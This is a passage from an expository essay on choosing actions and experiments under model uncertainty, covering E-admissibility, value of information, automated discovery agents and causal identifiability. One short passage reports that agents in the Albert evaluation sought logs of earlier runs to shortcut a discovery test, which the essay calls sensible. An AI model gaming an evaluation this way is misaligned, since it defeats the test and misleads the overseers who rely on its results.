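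|---|---|
| Claim | Dose 8 is better than dose 5 |
| Assumption about the mechanism | The benefit keeps rising between dose 5 and dose 8 |
| Assumption about the measurements | The clinic records every harmful effect |
| What the data identify | The payoff of doses up to 5; the payoff of dose 8 only under the first assumption |
| What would refute the claim | Signs of toxicity at dose 8 in a small test |

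If the answer remains unidentified, the system should issue a multiplicity statement instead of a single answer. The statement gives the range of compatible answers, or a set of clearly different mechanisms, and marks the conclusions that hold across all of them. McCormick also wants researchers to test such claims on interventions and new environments, where rival mechanisms make different predictions.

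McCormick accepts that a preference for simple models often works, but he treats it as an assumption that singles out one model. A researcher who relies on this preference should therefore state how they measured simplicity, which rival models would survive without it, and what evidence could show that the choice was wrong. For models A and B, the researcher would have to state that the whole preference for A amounts to about three bits in one particular language.

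Another objection is that ensembles and well-calibrated probabilities already express this kind of uncertainty. McCormick answers that they mostly measure uncertainty about more data of the same kind. They help when they reveal a disagreement about mechanisms, which the pea networks only partly did.

Critics could also call the standard too strict, since much useful science proceeds without identifying a mechanism. McCormick agrees that partial evidence can rule out explanations and justify provisional action, and asks only that researchers label it as partial. He also agrees that a single mechanism is enough when every compatible mechanism gives the same answer to the question. But he worries that language models add further claims to that answer on which the mechanisms disagree.

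### Programs that answer only when all models agree

Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, built this rule into a program that translates questions into database queries. The program learns from examples how to map words to parts of a query, and it answers "don't know" unless every mapping that fits the examples gives the same result. From "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa", it can work out "area of Ohio", because every mapping that fits those three examples produces the same query for the fourth phrase.

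The program's answers are provably all correct if the true mapping is among the candidates, and no program with the same candidates and the same guarantee can answer more questions. There are infinitely many mappings to check, but the program compares only two, drawn at random from a suitable distribution. Because the mappings are linear, if any of them disagree about a question, two random ones almost certainly will too. On a standard set of geography questions, the program made no mistakes and produced the full query for 59% of them. Allowing for errors in the training examples lets in more mappings, so they all agree on fewer questions.

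The guarantee disappears when a system consults only a few models. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of four language models from different families answered only when all four agreed. On a set of mathematics problems, the panel answered 85% of the questions and was right on 99.5% of those. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, its unanimous answers were right only 77% of the time, because the models shared some errors. Repeated runs of a single model have the same weakness. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), three of the four AI agents tested reached 87–88% accuracy by answering only when three runs agreed, which left roughly 40% of the tasks unanswered. On 5.5% to 10% of tasks, the agents were consistently wrong, and comparing runs could not reveal these errors.

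### Choosing an action with a set of probabilities

A program that translates questions can reply "don't know", but somebody still has to choose the patient's dose. Manski argues that decision-makers can make such choices without first accepting one hypothesis and rejecting the rest. The philosopher Isaac Levi developed a rule for doing so, which he defines in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (1999). The agent may choose only E-admissible options, which are those with the highest expected payoff under at least one of the probabilities it has not ruled out.

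In the dose example, let p be the probability of model A. The expected payoffs are:

dose 5: 5

dose 8: 8p − 20(1 − p) = 28p − 20

test first: 7p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 3p

The test beats dose 5 when p is above 1/3, and it beats dose 8 when p is below 0.96. If every probability in the agent's set lies between these limits, the test is the only E-admissible option. The agent can then choose the test without knowing which model is true, or even how probable each one is.

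The colleagues with priors of 0.88 and 0.9, who chose different doses when they could not test, would therefore both run the test. Their agreement depends on how much the test reduces the payoff. If it reduced the payoff by 2 instead of 1, testing would be best only for probabilities between 2/3 and 0.92.

The set also must not be too wide. If it contains every probability from 0 to 1, all three options are E-admissible, and evidence that falls short of proof will never narrow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this belief inertia. Suppose the agent observes something 1,000 times as probable under model A as under model B. A prior of 0.01 for model A rises to about 0.91, so an agent that starts with a range from 0.01 to 0.99 can learn. An agent that starts from complete ignorance cannot, because its set always includes priors small enough to stay close to 0 after the same evidence.

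### How E-admissibility differs from the worst-case rule

In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues point out that E-admissibility and the maxmin rule for sets of priors both reject an option if some other option beats it under every probability in the set. If those probabilities all lie between 1/3 and 0.96, both rules therefore choose the test. Levi gives an example in which the rules disagree. An agent can accept one of two gambles or decline both, and it regards every probability of the first state as possible.

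| Option | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 55 | −45 |
| Gamble 2 | −45 | 55 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 |

The expected payoffs of the two gambles always add up to 10, so at least one of them is worth 5 or more. Declining is therefore never best, whatever the probability, and Levi's rule excludes it. Maxmin requires the agent to decline, because either gamble could lose 45. Levi's rule would allow the agent to decline if only the first gamble were available, so adding the second makes declining unacceptable. Levi accepts this consequence because he sees no grounds for choosing an option that is not best under any probability the agent takes seriously.

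Sequences of choices cause a different problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga made well known. Suppose someone offers an agent two bets on a coin of unknown bias, one after the other. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Depending on the bias, each bet alone could be better or worse than not betting, so the agent may refuse both. But accepting both guarantees a profit of 5. Elga concluded that rational agents need exact probabilities, though he later acknowledged that some rules for sets of probabilities forbid refusing both bets. Levi answered a similar worry by arguing that an agent who expects both offers should treat them as one decision. Refusing both is then worse than accepting both under every probability, so it is not E-admissible.

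### When several actions remain

Suppose the test is unavailable and the agent's probabilities for model A range from 0.7 to 0.95. Dose 5 is best if the probability is below 0.893 and dose 8 is best if it is above, so both doses are E-admissible.

The agent could abstain. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) studies rules, learned from records, that can recommend treatment, recommend against it or make no recommendation. But a patient who receives no recommendation is still either treated or left untreated, so the designers have to choose a default and compare its payoff with those of the other options.

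It could also defer to a person. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) describes a program that imitates a human demonstrator and asks for help when it is unsure what the demonstrator would do. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator, takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it, and asks for help the rest of the time. Suppose one model assigns an 80% chance to a doctor giving dose 5 and 20% to dose 6, while another assigns 50% to each. The program gives dose 5 in 50% of cases, gives dose 6 in 20%, and asks the doctor in the other 30%. Deferring helps only if the person has information the program lacks. A doctor with the same low-dose records can't tell model A from model B either.

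If time allows, the agent can keep analyzing. The planner in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) acts at once if, given the known size of its world model's errors, only one action could still be best. Otherwise it keeps checking until one action is left or its computing budget runs out.

An agent that must choose immediately needs another rule. Levi allows it to pick the E-admissible option with the highest minimum expected payoff, which is dose 5. He regards this choice as expressing the agent's values, not a judgement that model B is likely. Other agents may choose by a different standard.

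Manski favours minimax regret, under which the best choice can be to divide a group of patients between treatments. Of 28 patients, three would get dose 8 and the other 25 would get dose 5. If model A is true, the 25 patients each miss 3 units of benefit, a total regret of 75. If model B is true, the three patients each lose 25 units, which is also 75. The largest possible regret is 84 if everybody gets dose 5, and 700 if everybody gets dose 8. The division deliberately exposes three people to a possibly toxic dose for a modest reduction in the largest regret. Their outcomes would also show which model is true, so every later patient could receive the better dose.

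## Running experiments that separate the models

Dividing patients between the two doses reveals the true model only as a by-product, whereas an experiment is designed to reveal it before the agent commits itself. The case for experimenting is that the other four responses leave the odds between models A and B at 9 to 1, while one clear result at dose 8 can settle which model is true.

Under most of the rules discussed so far, an agent chooses the test when it is available. Only the agent that trusts model A alone and the strict worst-case agent always refuse it.

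### What a test is worth

If the agent has to choose immediately, its best option is dose 8, with an expected payoff of 5.2. If it could first learn the true model for free, it would give dose 8 under model A and dose 5 under model B:

0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 5 = 7.7

The information is therefore worth 7.7 − 5.2 = 2.5 units. The test reduces the payoff by 1, which leaves 6.7, and it would be worth running for any reduction below 2.5. The whole gain comes from cases where model B is true, because under model A the agent gives dose 8 with or without the test. Model B has a 10% probability, and the test prevents a loss of 25 units if it is true, so the expected gain is 2.5 units.

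This quantity is the value of information, which Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, traces to a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard:

value of information = average over possible results of (best expected payoff after the result) − best expected payoff now

A result has value only if it could change the agent's choice. Suppose dose 8 damages the liver in one version of model B and the kidneys in another, with a payoff of −20 in both. A test that separated the two versions but gave no evidence about model A might interest a pharmacologist, but it would be worth nothing to this agent.

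### Expected information gain

Scientists often want to know which model is true without having a particular decision in mind. In 1956 Dennis Lindley proposed ranking experiments by how much they reduce uncertainty about the models. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H = −Σ P(M) × log₂ P(M)

The entropy of the probabilities assigned to two models is 1 bit when the models are equally probable and 0 when one is certain. An experiment's expected information gain is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the result.

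Murphy derives information gain from the value of information. Suppose an agent's only task is to report a probability for each model, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one. Its best report is its posterior, and its expected score is then minus the posterior's entropy. The value of information, which is the expected improvement in this score, therefore equals the expected reduction in entropy. This makes information gain the value of information for an agent that cares only about identifying the model.

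An agent that must choose a dose can rank the same test quite differently. The table shows the value of a perfectly reliable test, before subtracting its price, for different probabilities of model A.

| Probability of model A | Expected information gain | Value for choosing the dose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 bit | 1.50 |
| 0.893 | 0.49 bits | 2.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 bits | 2.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 bits | 0.25 |

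The information gain is largest when the two models are equally probable. The value for the decision is largest at a probability of 0.893, where the agent is indifferent between the two doses. At 0.5, the agent is less sure which model is true, but it would give dose 5 anyway, so it has less to gain from finding out.

An imperfect test can still be worth most of the price of a perfect one. Suppose a blood test shows a warning sign in 80% of cases if model B is true and in 10% if model A is true. A second formula, equivalent to the first, gives its information gain:

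information gain = H(result) − Σ P(M) × H(result | M)

The first term is the total uncertainty about the result, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the true model. Here they are 0.66 and 0.49 bits, so the gain is about 0.16 bits, roughly a third of what the perfect test provides. But a warning sign lowers the probability of model A to 0.53, enough for the agent to switch to dose 5. The agent's expected payoff with the blood test is 6.93, so the test is worth 1.73, more than two thirds of the value of the perfect test.

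### Choosing the experiment where predictions differ most

Information gain is often hard to calculate when results are continuous measurements. In 1967 George Box and William Hill published a simpler criterion for choosing among mechanistic models. If every model predicts a number and the measurement noise has the same standard deviation σ under all of them, the criterion reduces to

score = Σ P(i) × P(j) × (prediction of i − prediction of j)² / σ², over all pairs of models i and j

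The best experiment is the one where the probable models' predictions differ most relative to the noise. In the dose example, every dose up to 5 scores zero. Dose 8 scores 0.9 × 0.1 × 28² / σ², which is about 0.7 if σ is 10.

The score is good for ranking experiments but does not measure information. If σ were 1, dose 8 would score about 71, although no experiment can give the agent more than the 0.47 bits it lacks. The score also doesn't account for the experiment's purpose, so an experiment that separates the two versions of model B would score high if their predictions for some blood marker differed enough.

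### How the Model Discovery Agent works

Murphy's Model Discovery Agent uses a score of this kind in a loop with a language model. The language model only suggests what form a model might take, while numerical programs fit the models, weight them and choose the experiments. In one set of tests, the agent has to find the law that relates the speed of a simulated enzyme reaction to seven settings: the concentrations of four substances, the amount of enzyme, the temperature and the acidity.

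1. It starts with three measurements, nine textbook laws and up to 12 more that the language model proposes.
2. It fits the constants in each law to the data and gives the law a weight proportional to e^(−BIC/2). BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, is N × ln(RSS/N) + C × ln N, where N is the number of measurements, RSS is the sum of squared errors and C is the number of constants. With 25 measurements, an extra constant divides a law's weight by 5 unless it improves the fit.
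3. It searches the whole range of the seven settings for the combination on which the weighted laws disagree most.
4. It measures the reaction at that combination and fits all the laws again.
5. If the best law fits badly, it sends the data, the laws already tried and their errors to the language model, which proposes six different laws. The agent keeps at most 24 in total.

Step 5 matters because Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among laws already on the list. In one run, poor fits led the agent to request new laws after 6 measurements and again after 15, and one of the laws from the second request sharply reduced the error. Murphy also ran a version limited to the nine textbook laws, and after 15 measurements the full agent's pass rate was 33 percentage points higher than that version's.

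### Results on enzymes, glucose and neurons

Murphy tested the agent on three groups of simulated systems, with GPT-5.6-Luna as the language model, and scored it each time on how well it predicted experiments it had not run.

| Systems | Experiments (given + chosen) | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 enzyme reactions | 3 + 22 | LLM-AutoSciLab, which combines a language model with a program that searches for equations; a language model predicting directly from the data | Passed in 78.4% of runs, against 15.8% for LLM-AutoSciLab |
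| 30 patients with type 1 diabetes | 2 + 4 | Two standard methods for fitting time series; direct prediction | Best at predicting glucose, level with the standard methods on insulin |
| 6 neurons | 2 + 8 | Versions of the agent that ignore random variation in the cell; direct prediction | Lowest error for the versions that include random variation |

The Model Discovery Agent beat LLM-AutoSciLab by a large margin on enzymes, but Murphy gave LLM-AutoSciLab fewer measurements than its designers did. With so few measurements, its rule for choosing a final equation favoured equations that overfitted. Murphy corrected the rule, which reduced LLM-AutoSciLab's error at 10 measurements about ninefold, but the system still did much worse than the Model Discovery Agent.

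Murphy also tested whether choosing the experiments mattered by having the agent measure 12 of the reactions under random conditions instead. After 15 measurements, the error with chosen experiments was about 31% of the error with random ones. With a different method of weighting the laws, it was about 13%.

A language model that predicted directly from the data did not benefit in the same way. It did slightly better with enzyme measurements it had chosen itself than with those the agent had chosen. An experiment that separates two explicit equations doesn't necessarily help a model that predicts without equations.

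### Where the agent settled on a wrong law

In more than a fifth of the enzyme runs, the agent's law still failed the accuracy threshold after all 25 measurements. Murphy gives the example of a reaction whose speed is proportional to a power of the substrate concentration, so it keeps rising as more substrate is added. After 15 measurements, the agent had chosen a law in which the speed levels off. The two curves can look alike at moderate concentrations, but they would lead a chemist to opposite conclusions about whether adding much more substrate is worthwhile. LLM-AutoSciLab met the accuracy threshold on this reaction with a law close to the true one.

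Accurate predictions did not guarantee the right law either. For another reaction, the agent passed with a law that multiplied the true one by three unnecessary factors. Murphy scores predictions and does not require the agent to recover a unique mechanism, because different mechanisms can predict the same results under intervention. This scoring is reasonable if new experiments resemble the test, but a chemist could mistake the extra factors for real effects.

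The glucose results show how confident the agent can become in a simplified model. After six experiments on one simulated patient, it gave a single model 99.81% of the weight. The simulator tracks 13 hidden quantities and the agent's models may contain at most six, so none of the candidates could be the true model. The weight means only that this model did much better than the others.

A neuron's ion channels open and close at random, which can make the cell fire when a noise-free calculation predicts silence. Murphy compared two explanations of a noisy cell's behaviour, one of them true. A calculation that ignored the channel noise strongly favoured the false explanation, while one that simulated the noise favoured the true one. A well-chosen experiment can't correct this kind of error, because the agent miscalculates the probability of the result.

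### BoxingGym

BoxingGym, a benchmark from Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues, tests AI agents on ten small scientific problems, such as how an animal's length depends on its age or how a disease spreads through a population. The agent chooses up to ten observations and then predicts new ones. Murphy compared the Model Discovery Agent with Box's Apprentice on seven of the problems, using an older language model, Claude Opus 4.7. In Box's Apprentice, the language model writes one model at a time and chooses the next experiment itself.

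On the five problems without hidden variables, the Model Discovery Agent did as well as the Apprentice or better. Its advantage was very large on one problem and small or absent on two others. On two of the five, the Apprentice did worse than a language model that predicted from the data without writing a model.

The other two problems show when careful design adds little. In one, the agent observes a handful of single answers, then predicts which students will answer which questions correctly. Both systems got worse as they collected more data, and ended up less accurate than if they had always guessed the overall success rate. In the other, the agent looks for hidden sources of a signal by measuring its strength at different places. Choosing places where the models disagreed worked no better than choosing at random. Murphy also tried a score that counted uncertainty about both the number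 and positions of the sources. It did worse than random choice, because the signal is extremely strong next to a source and the agent kept measuring around one suspected position.

### Albert in worlds with unfamiliar laws

A language model may recognise a textbook reaction and recall its law instead of discovering it. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) tried to rule this out by inventing laws. They built five simulated worlds, one each for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and cause and effect. Each world has about five rules that differ from those on Earth.

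Their system, Albert, consists of several copies of a language model with different roles. One explores the world, and another proposes hypotheses and experiments to test them. A third chooses the experiment that seems most useful, and a fourth carries it out with the simulated instruments. Albert doesn't calculate a posterior or information gain, so the choice of experiment depends on the language model's judgement. It stops after 24 hours, or earlier if it concludes that it has found all the rules.

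Scores rose steeply across the models ARIA tested, up to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in mid-2026. GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world and all but one of the causal relationships. Gemini 3.5 Flash found every causal relationship but only two of the chemistry rules. In ecology, physics and genetics, neither model found more than three of the five rules, and there were some rules that no model found.

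These results count against the view that language models can only recombine laws they have already seen. They are less informative about how well Albert would advise someone who had to act. The scores come from the best of three runs, with no penalty for false rules. As Rowstron and Chadha point out, a system that finds three rules and invents two others can score the same as one that finds only those three. An agent that acted on the invented rules could do a lot of damage.

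In another problem, Albert had to mix 40 compounds into the best possible material, with 15 free experiments and a penalty for each further one. When Albert could write its own programs, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average but used about 159 experiments, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4. Measurements were noisy, so a mixture could look excellent by luck, and a careful agent would use some of its experiments to repeat promising results.

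In early runs, some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts, which were the easiest source of information. Reading them is a sensible way to get the answer, but it ruins a test of discovery, so ARIA had to isolate the runs from each other.

All of these worlds are simulated, but Murphy describes a system, AutoCog (2026), that ran experiments on human volunteers online. Its language-model agents propose competing theories of how people make decisions and design experiments to separate them. AutoCog found a new rule for how people combine several cues, and its developers confirmed the rule on new participants in a preregistered test.

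### Simulations that favour random experiments

*Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, by Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman, reports simulations in which groups of artificial scientists learned most when they chose experiments at random, which seems to contradict all of the above.

The world to be learned was a cloud of points in 20 or 100 dimensions, grouped into 2, 10 or 30 clusters. Each scientist's theory was a small neural network that compressed an observation into three or six numbers and reconstructed it. In an experiment, the scientist set the value of one dimension and observed the others. Some scientists looked near earlier observations that their theory explained well (confirmation) or badly (falsification), or near those on which two scientists' theories disagreed. Others looked for observations as different as possible from earlier ones, or chose at random.

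Across about 9,000 simulations, choosing experiments at random produced the theories that best described the whole world, with novelty second and confirmation last. The order nearly reversed when Dubova and colleagues scored each theory only on the data its own group had collected. Scientists who used their theories to choose experiments had gathered a narrow set of observations that were easy to explain, so they appeared to do well. Training the scientists first on up to 100 random observations each did not change the ranking.

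In *An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research* (2023), Musslick, Hewson and colleagues, including Dubova, repeated the comparison using four established models of human cognition as the truth. The theory was a simple regression, fitted to ten new experiments in each of 50 rounds. Choosing experiments on which two versions of the regression disagreed did worse than random choice for all four models. Falsification did worse than random choice for three models but better for the fourth, a model of how people choose between gambles. Musslick and colleagues blame the failures on narrow sampling, although falsification also sampled narrowly for the model where it did better.

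### When random choice is better

The simulations differ from the dose example in several ways that favour random choice. A network that compresses everything into six numbers can't represent 30 clusters in 100 dimensions exactly, so none of the theories was correct. When two theories are both wrong, testing where they disagree may not improve either one the most. The final score also covered the whole world, which a random sample represents well. An agent choosing a dose, however, needs to answer only one question. If it tested a random whole-number dose from 0 to 8, only three of the nine doses would separate models A and B, so it would need three tests on average to get one useful result.

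The strategy that Dubova and colleagues call disagreement is also weaker than the one Box and Hill proposed. It searches near observations the scientists have already made, so they rarely reach distant regions where their theories might differ much more. The Model Discovery Agent searches the entire range of conditions and can add new kinds of law when the old ones fail. These differences probably explain much of why chosen experiments beat random ones in the enzyme tests. However, Musslick's disagreement strategy considered every possible experiment and still lost. It compared two regressions, neither of which was the true model.

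Targeted experiments work best when at least one candidate model is close to the truth and the candidates differ only in a small part of the range. An agent that doubts its whole list of models should sample more widely. A little random exploration may not be enough, since Dubova's theory-driven scientists already chose a tenth of their experiments at random.

The illusion of success is a particular risk for automated systems. In the enzyme tests, the Model Discovery Agent decided whether to request new laws by checking how well its best law fitted the measurements it had already made. If those measurements happened to be easy to explain, it would not request any. Holding back a few randomly chosen experiments and using them only to test the final model would give a fairer check.

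Dubova thinks it is too early for scientists to abandon planned experiments and advises them instead to examine their assumptions about which strategies work, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026).

### Tests that are dangerous under one of the models

The test in the dose example reduces the payoff by 1 whichever model is true. Real tests are often harmless under one model and harmful under another. Suppose the test still costs 1 under model A but costs c under model B. It is worth running if

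0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × c < 2.5

which means that c must be below 16. To decide whether the test is safe enough, the agent has to rely on the same untested probability of 0.1 that made it want the test. If model B were really more probable than the agent thinks, the test would also be more dangerous than it thinks.

As a precaution, the agent could begin with a smaller step. If the payoffs change in a straight line between doses 5 and 8, dose 6 yields 6 under model A and about −3.3 under model B. Without noise, one patient at dose 6 would reveal the true model, with a third of the harm that dose 8 would cause. If the results are noisy, the agent needs nine times as many patients at dose 6 for the same strength of evidence, because the gap between the predictions is a third as wide. Under model B, nine patients at dose 6 lose 75 units in total, compared with 25 for one patient at dose 8. Small steps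 are still better if a severe reaction is permanent and a mild one passes, which is the usual reason for raising doses gradually.

Some experiments eliminate the choice they are meant to inform. For example, someone who releases a self-spreading organism to find out whether it spreads can no longer decide not to release it. Value-of-information calculations apply only when the agent can still choose freely after seeing the result, so the agent has to evaluate an irreversible experiment as an action, by its full consequences under each model.

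Even a reversible experiment may be wrong to run on people. At a probability of 0.893, the two doses have equal expected payoffs, so by the agent's own estimate, assigning them to patients at random does not lower the expected payoff. The experiment's result is also most valuable at this probability. The related principle of equipoise in medical ethics permits a randomised trial only while there is real uncertainty about which treatment is better. But doses with equal expected payoffs can carry very different risks. The patients on dose 8 would face an 11% chance of being poisoned, and the decision to accept that risk belongs to them.

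A simulator lets an agent run dangerous experiments without harming anyone. The simulator that Murphy adapted for the glucose tests descends from one that the US Food and Drug Administration accepted in place of animal trials for early tests of insulin control. But a simulator is itself a world model. If its programmers built it on model A, dose 8 will look safe no matter how often the agent repeats the simulated experiment.

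### Learning without intervening

Researchers cannot manipulate stars or rerun an ice age. In *Intervention and Experiment*, Mikhalevich draws on studies from several sciences to argue that researchers can uncover causes without intervening. In *Observations, Experiments, and Arguments for Epistemic Superiority in Scientific Methodology*, Boyd and Matthiessen (2023) reject the general claim that experiments give better evidence than observations, because researchers can get the usual benefits of an experiment without physically manipulating anything.

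The scores for choosing experiments also work for choosing observations. An agent can calculate where its models' predictions differ most and then look for cases where those conditions have already occurred. For the drug, these might be patients who took dose 8 by mistake. Their records could separate models A and B without anyone giving a dangerous dose on purpose. The records would mislead the agent, however, if these patients were unusually frail, or if hospitals recorded only the mistakes that ended badly.

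## Whether more data of the same kind can single out one model

Experiments cost money and sometimes put people at risk, so an agent has good reason to ask whether more records could answer the same questions. People who choose one model, or average over several, can hope that a large enough dataset will correct a poor starting preference. People who insist on experiments reply that for some questions no amount of such data will do this. Theorems show that whether more records are enough depends on what the agent is willing to assume about the system.

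### Causal graphs that imply the same data

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Suppose a clinic records whether each patient took a drug (X), whether a blood marker was normal (Y) and whether the patient recovered (Z). In one graph, the drug normalises the marker and a normal marker leads to recovery:

X → Y → Z

In a rival graph, the doctor looks at the marker first and mostly gives the drug to patients whose marker is already normal:

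X ← Y → Z

Both graphs imply that recovery is more common among patients who took the drug, and that this difference vanishes among patients with the same marker result. They also tie exactly in their probabilities. The rules of probability guarantee that

P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

so for any numbers that go with the first graph, there are numbers for the second that give every possible record the same probability.

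Suppose half the patients take the drug. The marker is normal in 80% of those who take it and 20% of those who don't. Of the patients with a normal marker, 90% recover, compared with 10% of those with an abnormal one.

| | X → Y → Z | X ← Y → Z |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery in the records among patients who took the drug | 74% | 74% |
| Recovery if the doctor gives everybody the drug | 74% | 50% |
| Recovery if some other treatment normalises every marker | 90% | 90% |
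| Patients taking the drug if some other treatment normalises every marker | 50% | 80% |

Changing the marker affects recovery in both graphs, but it affects who takes the drug only in the second. Changing who takes the drug affects recovery only in the first.

Graphs are Markov equivalent when they imply the same conditional independences, meaning they agree on which variables are unrelated once others are held fixed. Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl showed in 1990 that this happens exactly when two graphs link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders. A collider is a variable that receives arrows from two others that have no direct link. For example, two unrelated diseases may both cause fever. They are independent in the whole population, but among feverish patients, ruling out one disease makes the other more likely. No other arrangement of the arrows between fever and the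 two diseases produces this pattern, so ordinary records can reveal a collider, and more records make the finding more reliable.

When every variable is directly linked to every other, there are no independences to find. Ten such variables allow 3,628,800 equivalent graphs, one for each possible ordering of the variables.

Even this partial knowledge requires assumptions. The variables must not cause each other in loops, effects must not cancel out exactly, and the records must include every common cause. A clinic can rarely be sure of the last condition. If the patients' unrecorded constitution influences both treatment and recovery, more models fit the data than these graphs include.

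### Breaking the tie with noise or with interventions

The shape of the random variation in two variables can sometimes show which one causes the other. Suppose X is the roll of one die, and Y is X plus the roll of another. To model Y as the cause of X, we would have to write X as a multiple of Y plus noise that is independent of Y. But X must be 1 when Y is 2 and can be anything from 1 to 6 when Y is 7, so the noise would have to depend on Y.

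If X and the noise instead follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with the same spread, X equals half of Y plus noise that is independent of Y, so the reverse model also fits perfectly. In 2006 Shohei Shimizu and colleagues showed that when effects are linear and the noise terms are independent and non-Gaussian, observational data identify the whole graph, so in that case more data of the same kind does single out one model.

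Non-Gaussian noise is common, and an analyst can check for it. Linear effects are less common, although later methods allow some nonlinear ones. The hardest assumption to defend is again that nobody has left out a common cause. If that assumption is false, the method may report an arrow that doesn't exist. The method also can't help with the yes-or-no records above, where both graphs match every probability.

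An intervention needs fewer assumptions. A single trial that assigns the drug at random distinguishes between the two graphs in the table. For larger systems, *Beyond identifiability* (2026) cites a 2005 result by Frederick Eberhardt and colleagues that the number of interventions needed grows at least logarithmically with the number of variables.

A numbering scheme shows how so few experiments can be enough. Numbering 1,000 variables from 0 to 999 in binary takes ten digits. Each digit gets one experiment, which randomises every variable with a 1 in that place. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so some experiment randomises one but not the other, which shows the direction of any link between them. But few laboratories can set hundreds of variables at once, and setting them one at a time could take nearly a thousand experiments.

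### Variables that nobody has recorded

So far somebody has already decided what to measure. An AI system often starts with images or sensor readings and has to work out the underlying variables as well. Suppose two independent factors, the severity of a disease and the patient's frailty, determine what a medical scan looks like, and both follow a standard Gaussian distribution. Now define two new factors:

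u₁ = (severity + frailty) / √2

u₂ = (severity − frailty) / √2

This is a rotation by 45 degrees combined with a reflection. The new factors are also independent standard Gaussians, and a program can generate exactly the same scans from them by first converting them back, so no number of scans can distinguish the two pairs. But a treatment that lowers only severity changes one factor in the original model and both in the new one.

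*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2018) proves that this problem is general. "Disentangled" means that each learned variable tracks one underlying factor. For any two or more independent factors, infinitely many models produce the same data from thoroughly mixed versions of those factors. The factors don't have to be Gaussian, because one can convert each factor to a percentile, convert the percentile to the matching Gaussian value, rotate the Gaussian values together, and convert back. The dice example avoided this problem because the effects were linear, while here the function that turns factors into scans can be anything.

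Locatello and colleagues stress in a 2020 commentary that the result holds even with infinite data. They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets and found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled ones without labels. However, they accept that real data may have structure that leads some methods to the right factors. The proof covers only independent factors, though in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) they expect a similar result for dependent ones.

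Part of the ambiguity is harmless. Researchers usually aim to identify the factors up to permutation and component-wise transformation, which *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) writes as

Z_j = ψ_j(Z*_π(j))

The learned variables Z_j match the true variables Z* one to one, but perhaps in a different order (π) and on different scales (ψ_j). McCormick proves that some ambiguity of this kind remains even when each group of measurements depends on just one hidden variable, and that independent measurement noise does not remove it. The rotation is a worse ambiguity because it mixes the variables.

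In 2020 Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues showed that recording one extra variable, such as which hospital produced each scan, can rule out the mixtures. Suppose severity and frailty both have a variance of 1 in the first hospital, but severity has a variance of 4 in the second. The rotated factors are still independent in the first hospital but have a correlation of 0.6 in the second. An agent that assumes the true factors are independent within each hospital can therefore reject the rotated pair.

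If the means and variances of n factors both change, the theorem requires at least 2n + 1 sufficiently different settings, so ten factors need at least 21 hospitals. Hospitals plausibly differ in this way. The theorem also assumes that severity and frailty are independent within each hospital, which is less plausible because frail people often become more seriously ill. Finally, the factors must affect the scans in the same way everywhere, and they don't if the hospitals use different scanners.

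### How many interventions reveal hidden causes

Later work lets the hidden variables cause one another. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) summarises a 2023 result by Squires and colleagues. If causes act linearly and the measurements are linear mixtures of the hidden variables, one perfect intervention on each hidden variable is enough to identify the model, and in the worst case necessary. A perfect intervention sets a variable and cuts it off from its usual causes, as an insulin pump would if it could hold blood sugar at a fixed level. Another 2023 result, by Buchholz and colleagues, allows almost any nonlinear mixture but still requires causes to act linearly, with Gaussian noise.

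Many real actions are soft interventions, which change how a variable responds to its causes without cutting it off from them. A diet does this to blood sugar. According to *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025), soft interventions only partly identify the graph. Assuming one clean intervention per variable is fairly realistic for biologists who switch off single genes, but much less realistic for a hospital or an economy, where nobody knows what the hidden variables are and most changes affect several at once.

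Researchers have therefore looked for weaker requirements. *Beyond identifiability* proves that, under its assumptions, the number of environments needed can grow with only the logarithm of the number of hidden variables, even if nobody knows which variables each intervention changed. This is possible because each environment can change many variables at once. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) requires only that mechanisms vary enough between environments while the function that produces the measurements stays the same, so it needs no single-variable interventions. In general, according to *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), the analyst must limit which parts of the system may change. An agent that pools a million records from 21 hospitals and deletes the hospital names loses the information these theorems use,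 which is the environment each record came from.

Identifying the hidden variables may still not be enough to act. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) constructs a case in which the assumptions hold and the data identify the hidden model, up to the order and scale of its variables, but the model still gives wrong predictions for the actions that produced the data. The agent also needs assumptions about how its real actions correspond to interventions in the model.

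### Inferring goals from behaviour

An AI system that learns what people want by watching them has to infer another kind of hidden variable, a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer this function from behaviour.

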